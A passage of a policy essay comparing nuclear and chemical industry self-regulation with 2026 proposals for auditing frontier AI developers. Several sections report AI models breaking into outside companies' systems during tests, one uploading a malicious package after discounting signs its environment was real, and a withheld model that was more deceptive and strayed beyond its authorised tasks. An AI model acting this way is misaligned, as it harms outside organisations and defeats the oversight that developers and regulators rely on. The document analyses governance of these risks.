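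The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down. INPO normally keeps its findings about individual plants confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems. The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's president called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". When the company submitted a plan to reopen, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives eventually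 lost their jobs.

The Peach Bottom case established INPO's reputation, but INPO had pressed the company privately for more than two years before the government closed the plant. INPO's criticism probably had more influence after the closure, when the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study based on more than a hundred interviews, remains the fullest account of how INPO changed the industry. Rees writes that before Three Mile Island, each utility operated in isolation. Afterwards, the utilities realised that an accident at the worst plant could ruin even the best utility, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Rees found self-regulation surprisingly successful, but he also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

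### How much INPO achieved

According to INPO's 2007 report, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels.

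INPO cannot take all the credit for this. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every utility joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO may have been most persuasive where safety improvements also increased profits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial.

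Critics' best evidence came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in March 2002. Cooling water had leaked through cracks at the top of the reactor vessel and left deposits of boric acid, which corroded the steel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was about four inches by five and six inches deep, down to the vessel's stainless steel lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

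Signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998. If INPO kept to its usual schedule, its inspectors visited about twice between then and the corrosion's discovery. The NRC missed the corrosion too, and had let the owner postpone a shutdown that was meant for crack inspections. A later NRC task force blamed the agency, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on similar problems elsewhere. INPO doesn't publish its grades, so the public cannot check how it rated the plant.

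INPO responded by having managers at every American plant study what had gone wrong, and in 2003 it began special inspections for leaks and corrosion of this kind. This response shows that INPO can spread a lesson quickly. But Davis-Besse also shows that a private inspector and a government regulator can miss the same fault, especially if each assumes the other is looking.

### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it at the end of the decade. The industry needed to improve its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash compared such programmes and found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust.

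The association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, the safe handling of products by customers, and relations with neighbours. They specified what procedures companies should have but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

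Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, taken from a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

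In 1990 members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members, and over the next six years they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. The study is weak evidence that the programme did harm, but stronger evidence against any large benefit. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study period, so members could truthfully advertise progress that non-members were making at least as fast.

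Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies chose whether to join. Those with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose a company owns plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. Strict rules in New Jersey may force it to clean up there, which makes joining the programme cheaper for the whole company. Those rules should not directly change emissions in Louisiana, so the researchers can attribute a difference there to membership.

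By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The estimate assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, though they might well do so. The estimate also depends on how the data are handled. In an earlier draft, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution relative to a plant's size in most of their calculations, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some. They did not find in either version that the programme reduced the average member's pollution.

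### Why poor performers might join

King and Lenox explained the poor record partly by adverse selection, which occurs when a programme attracts the companies that outsiders would least want in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that membership improves a company's reputation and reduces pressure from regulators and campaigners, and that this is worth $5 million to a dirty company but only $2 million to a clean one, which was already under less pressure. Both pay $1 million in dues. If nobody checks their conduct, the dirty company gains $4 million and the clean one $1 million. If the programme enforces its code, and complying would cost the dirty company $6 million but the clean one nothing extra, the dirty company would lose $2 million by joining. It therefore stays out, while the clean one still gains $1 million.

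If the dirty company joins an unenforced programme, it has less reason to clean up because membership has already eased the pressure on it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company leaves the effort to others because much of the harm from its failures falls on the whole industry.

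The theory could explain why members were dirtier, but there are other possible explanations. The trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, and many had joined it before the programme existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, as we would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. A programme meant to spread good practice should also admit poor performers, provided they then improve.

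Members did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that reduction was worth an estimated $180 million a year.

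The same voluntary programme could reduce accidents but not pollution because different people bear the harm. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, so it benefits from advice on preventing explosions, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. AI developers may likewise act more readily on flaws that hurt their own customers than on risks to outsiders.

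### After outside certification

The trade association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, tried peer review in 1996. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that it changed little. In 1992 a consumer group had telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

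In 2002 the council approved certification by outside auditors, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified and to renew the certification every three years. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

The evidence so far on third-party certification is disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other plants. They found no discernible effect on average, although an earlier draft reported a reduction. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation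 of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

The auditors certified companies' management systems, but a company with good procedures for monitoring its waste can still produce a lot of it. Other companies may also have caught up on safety by then. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. Certification might have helped more if failing it had put a plant's insurance or permission to operate at risk.

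### Could AI developers police one another?

American nuclear utilities had reasons to discipline each other that AI developers only partly share. After Three Mile Island, the industry did not expand in the United States for more than three decades. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, points out that the utilities are also in effect each other's insurers, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes them share the cost of accidents. They competed little for customers, so a utility gained almost nothing from another's accident.

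An AI developer may gain a good deal from a rival's setback. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable for 18 days, its customers could go elsewhere. But OpenAI soon faced restrictions too, when officials asked it to limit the release of Sol. A serious accident could bring stricter laws for every developer, so they have some common interest in preventing one. Chemical companies had that interest and also shared a reputation, since polls showed that most people did not distinguish between them. These incentives were not enough to make the laggards improve. King and Lenox observed that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of them, even if they keep polluting.

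The number of companies looks more favourable, since only a handful develop frontier models and six of them made the September accord. INPO had to persuade 26 utilities in 2010, and Responsible Care had about 160 American members in 1996. Frontier developers use broadly similar technology, but disagree about how dangerous it is and whether anyone should be free to download it. Nuclear inspectors can rely on long-agreed signs of a badly run plant, while developers have no comparable agreement on when a model is too dangerous to release.

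INPO is finding it harder to unite a more varied industry. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and many new reactor developers are years from generating electricity. Meanwhile, the NRC planned fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considered the industry's safety culture strong. This reasoning is risky if the industry polices itself well partly because the NRC oversees it.

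Trade secrets would also make peer inspection harder. INPO's method depends on engineers from one company examining another's plant, and the head of the offshore drilling agency that replaced MMS doubted that oil companies would accept this. AI developers have even more to protect, since a rival's engineer could learn how to build a better model. INPO removes plants' names and commercial data from the lessons it circulates. An AI body could do the same and use permanent inspectors instead of engineers borrowed from other developers, though its inspectors might then fall behind the technology. Antitrust law may also limit how severely competitors can punish one another.

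The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. American officials showed in June 2026 that they could force a model off the market, but they used export law on doubtful grounds, and no statute specifies whom a private inspector should warn or what must happen next. Voluntary schemes without a regulator ready to step in have done badly elsewhere. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

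King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's plan, applies much the same reasoning to AI. It calls for binding federal standards and warns against leaving developers as the only people who can tell whether those standards have kept up with the technology.

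Insurers could penalise refusal, but an AI developer does not need an insurer's approval to release a model. For now, the penalty would have to come mainly from customers, investors or the government. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful, arguing from the record of nuclear power and aviation that industry groups can contribute expertise and money that a government lacks. That is plausible, but both industries also had a regulator that could stop them from operating.

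Any such body would also need to stay out of politics. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas chemical companies founded their association partly to resist regulation. The oil spill commission found the same conflict of interest at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling and was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". For years the institute opposed a rule requiring every offshore operator to adopt a full safety management system. The Interior Department announced the rule only in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

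That history is better evidence of corrosive capture at MMS than the football tickets were, because the industry lobbied against a particular safety rule and the rule did not appear. Showing that the lobbying caused the delay would still require records from inside the agency. An AI safety body that also represented developers in Washington would face a similar conflict, because weaker standards would cost those companies less.

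## The White House accord and the proposed industry-funded standards body

In the summer of 2026, models from at least four American developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*,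 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

By September, some of the companies' own leaders were calling for slower development. On the 29th, Trump hosted them for lunch at the White House, where six companies signed a short pledge to control and audit their models.

### What the companies promised

Under the September accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models must set up four layers of controls and audits, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

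1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes a separate assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
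4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump signed the accord, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the draft. The idea grew out of his conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the other guests, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials had helped shape the text.

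The accord has no penalties and nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Among the accord's backers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it, in Basu's words, as mission accomplished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

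An industry that drafts its own rules can be accused of capture, and several sources have described the industry's part in this accord. It is harder to show that the public lost anything. Trump already opposed federal AI legislation, and Johnson told reporters that consensus on it was "elusive", so the accord may not have displaced any stricter rule. The accord would look like corrosive capture if the companies had offered it to stop a law that Congress would otherwise have passed.

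The accord goes further than Executive Order 14409 in one respect, because its first layer applies during training and so covers what a model does inside the company before anyone plans a release. But none of the four layers gives a government tester a role, and each company designs its own controls. An audit could confirm that the controls work as the company intended without showing that they are adequate. Weak controls could therefore pass, much as chemical plants with certified management systems could keep polluting.

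### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now prefers for the technology. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), with the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as chair. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to computer systems and infrastructure, biological risks, and risks from models that escape control (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

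The task force first acted in response to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that reported late, although the June restrictions showed developers that officials might act.

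On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
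| Publish a dated plan ("roadmap") for building technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Semafor, which first reported the dates, wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The dates make a broken promise easier to notice, since in September a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely without breaking its word.

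Even with these dates, the accord leaves the most important terms to the companies. It sets no deadline for an auditor to finish, as Stan points out. The published terms also do not define an independent auditor, so an accounting firm with no experience of AI might qualify, as might a testing company that earns most of its income from developers. The terms do not specify how much of a model or its records the auditor may see. The auditor's report goes to the board, but the terms do not specify whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

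The order of the deadlines is also odd. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may begin with nothing to audit against. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be checking its own work. Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor, which favours firms the company already knows.

At the same meeting, the task force and the companies jointly announced that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption. That may be true, but when officials issue a reassurance together with the firms they oversee, the public cannot tell whether the officials checked it or took the companies' word.

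### How companies kept earlier promises

All six signatories except xAI had made similar pledges to the Biden White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that eventually made those pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

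The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six best performers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies did worst on the three questions about the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to obtain the model. The average on those questions was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

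These scores measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company might guard its weights well but score poorly because it keeps the details from potential thieves. The scores could also overstate the pledges' effect, because a company earned the point even for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and attribute them to the design of the pledges, which were often vague and which nobody monitored. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to fulfill it. The December deadlines include no such report.

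The second precedent is easier to assess. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain when a model would be too dangerous and what the company would do about it. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework. More than half of the published frameworks date from 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so most companies had not published one until the last weeks before the deadline or later.

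Many companies committed themselves to little in their published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8; the median was 18. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. Several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

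The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had proposed the standard they used, and they graded documents rather than conduct. They concede that low marks may be natural in such a young field, but a company that had adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent, so the standard was at least partly achievable. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, so the accord's demand for internal checks, outside auditors and board committees addresses a real gap.

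On this record, most of the six companies will probably hire an auditor by the end of December, because doing so is a single step with a deadline and any company that alone failed to do it would have a lot to lose. The record gives less reason to expect that the audits will be thorough.

### What an outside assessor can obtain

The best recent example of a searching assessment was unrelated to the accord. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

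Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's report may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Either way, METR had examined the speed of research inside a company, which no government review covers, and had published a conclusion that contradicted the company's own report.

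But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it believed the material could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since rivals would want evidence that explained how to make research go twice as fast, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything interesting. Because the public did not see the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and another assessor cannot check it. A second group could examine the unredacted material under the same terms of secrecy, as the colleges in Gujarat repeated a sample of the auditors' readings, but Anthropic would have to agree to that too.

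METR's independence is in dispute. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge its models.

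Some critics also object to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism. But a long-standing fear of AI should make an evaluator harsh, whereas closeness to the companies should make it lenient. METR's findings on Anthropic were unwelcome enough to count against the charge of leniency, at least in that case. The link through marriage is still a conflict of interest that most professions would want disclosed. But excluding everyone who has worked for a developer, or has a friend or spouse at one, would leave few people who could do the work.

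The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and has a reason to please them if it wants repeat business. The company's head of AI told Curi that many existing tests measure performance but not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but the reviewers would gain from a rival's failure. METR does not depend on the companies' money but still needs them to grant it access. If METR expects a harsh report to jeopardise future access, that concern can influence it much as a fee would.

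### Can the government punish a broken promise?

The FTC is the most likely enforcer. American law lets it act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, which can include safety. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

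The FTC's power is easier to use against some breaches of the accord than others. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. If the company merely missed the 31 December deadline, the agency would have to argue that customers had relied on a promise made to the president. The company could answer that it intended to keep the promise when it signed, and that few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's board committees. The accord's text would help the agency somewhat, because the signatories accept responsibility for developing their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". But a promise of "robust" controls is too vague for anyone to prove false.

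Punishment can also take years. In 2012 the FTC placed Facebook, now Meta, under a formal order after accusing it of breaking its privacy promises to users. The company paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order. The threat is therefore serious, but a first broken promise will usually lead to an order rather than a large fine, and developers could release several generations of models before a second violation leads to one.

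Politics also makes the threat harder to predict. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Days later he made the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Ferguson now helps to oversee the accord while his agency investigates two of the companies that signed it. His dual role could make the companies take the accord more seriously. It could also discourage the agency from finding that a pledge the president is proud of has failed, or let officials use an investigation to press a company on other matters.

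Private lawsuits may cost the companies more. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse their developer. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company preparing to sell shares must also be careful what it says about its safety audits, because investors can sue if a claim turns out to be false.

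### A release that OpenAI gave up

Companies sometimes hold back a model when no law requires it. On 28 September, the day before the White House lunch, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

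In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its next flagship product based on its own tests, while rivals were releasing theirs. No published case shows a government test leading a developer to do the same. The government tests that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 led only to fixes.

How far that supports self-regulation depends on why OpenAI did it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the company may have had commercial reasons to wait. Another incident like Hugging Face would also have been very damaging that autumn. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI ignored its safety staff before the summer's incidents and listened to them afterwards, so its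 restraint may not last once the damage from those incidents is forgotten.

### The Hassabis and Treasury proposals

On 14 July, two months before the accord, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, a more ambitious plan than separate audits. A board of independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight. The industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk praised the plan, according to Claims Journal.

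Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes participation as voluntary at first. Once the process had proved itself, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States.

The Treasury's version, which Scott Bessent helped develop, would create an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, as FINRA does. In July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had sped up their work after a new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, set off a fall in AI shares. They had not decided which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would supervise.

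A common body could get developers to agree to longer delays than a single examiner can, because a delay costs each developer less when its rivals wait too. In the earlier invented example, each day of delay costs a developer $10 million and refusal costs $200 million, so the examiner can hold a model for at most 20 days. Suppose that $7 million of the daily cost comes from rivals releasing their models in the meantime. If every leading developer accepts the same wait, each day costs only $3 million. The full 30 days then cost $90 million instead of $300 million, and the developer has reason to wait because refusing still costs $200 million.

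The voluntary stage would still be fragile, since one developer that refused to wait would make it harder for all the others to keep waiting. The compulsory stage would solve that problem but would probably need an act of Congress. FINRA can expel a broker from the business because federal law requires brokers to belong to it. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any power to license models, and a new order could not easily create that power without a statute authorizing it.

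SEC supervision is the weakest part of the Treasury plan. The SEC's job is to protect investors, and it has no evident expertise in biological weapons or deceptive software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public when the plan appeared. After the Alpine case, the SEC would also need to understand the tests well enough to review the regulator's harshest penalties, though the national laboratories could provide some of that knowledge.

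### Objections and replies

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that a body modeled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they list problems that its designers would have to solve first. Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI.

Industry funding is the most obvious problem. Nguyen and colleagues write that the closest parallel to developers paying their own examiners is bond issuers paying for ratings. FINRA's board has more seats for public members than for the industry, but they cite a concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. Defenders of Hassabis's plan have a good reply to the objection about funding. Gujarat's experiment suggests that examiners report more accurately when the firm cannot choose, dismiss or bargain with them, and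 a common fund could meet those conditions even if developers supplied all the money. In this respect the Hassabis plan is better than the accord, which leaves each company to hire its own auditor. But the advantage depends on developers being unable to withdraw their money, and they presumably could withdraw it while the scheme was voluntary.

The plan depends on competitors agreeing to delay their products, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. Critics who suspect the companies of wanting a cartel can point to this. The usual reply is that a government agency would approve the body's rules, as the SEC approves FINRA's, and that companies could still compete on price and quality while observing a fixed wait for safety tests. This reply addresses collusion among the leading companies better than the exclusion of other developers. If testing became a condition of American release,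 it would presumably apply to Kimi K3 and other cheap foreign models, so a body funded by American developers would help decide whether their rivals could enter the market. The risk of the body being used to keep rivals out would be lower if fees rose with revenue, the capability threshold exempted small developers, and developers' own staff took no part in individual decisions.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for stockbroking. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If it classified everything, it would become an extension of the intelligence services, and the public would learn no more than it has from the current framework. But if it avoided classified subjects,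 it would miss the most dangerous abilities. A workable compromise might be to publish which models the body had tested, for how long and with what overall result, while keeping the methods of attack secret.

The paper also objects that independence is of little use if the body sees only what a developer chooses to show it. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis's second stage would resolve much of this problem for public releases, because a developer that refused access could not sell its model in the United States. As described, however, the review would not cover models that a company used only internally, and neither does the review under the June order.

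Their last concern is measurement. Models change after testing, older tests become too easy to distinguish between new models, and examiners often do not report how uncertain their results are. Changing the board or the fees cannot fix these problems. They justify beginning with voluntary reviews, as Hassabis proposes, but they also make it doubtful that everyone will ever agree that the process has "proven itself". Developers who disliked the second stage could delay it by disputing the tests.

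Nguyen and colleagues' own design starts by separating three jobs: writing the safety specifications, building the testing equipment and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group, but not for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would use their money for the most expensive part of the work while keeping it away from the decisions where it could do most harm. But somebody else would have to fund the specifications reliably, and CAISI's $10 million a year is not an encouraging precedent.

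The administration has not taken up either version. It circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September a White House official told Curi that the leading companies needed to decide among themselves what they wanted, because "they haven't agreed on anything". The companies signed the accord less than two weeks later. By early December there was no public sign that the draft order had been revived. Each of the six signatories had until the end of that month to choose and hire its own auditor.

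## How AI companies have shaped US legislation

The September accord has no legal force, but several American states have passed binding laws on frontier models since 2025. AI companies and their investors have tried to soften these laws, have them copied, or get Congress to override them. The public can see more of these efforts than of the federal testing framework, because legislatures publish successive drafts and companies put many of their requests in letters.

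### What policy experts told researchers

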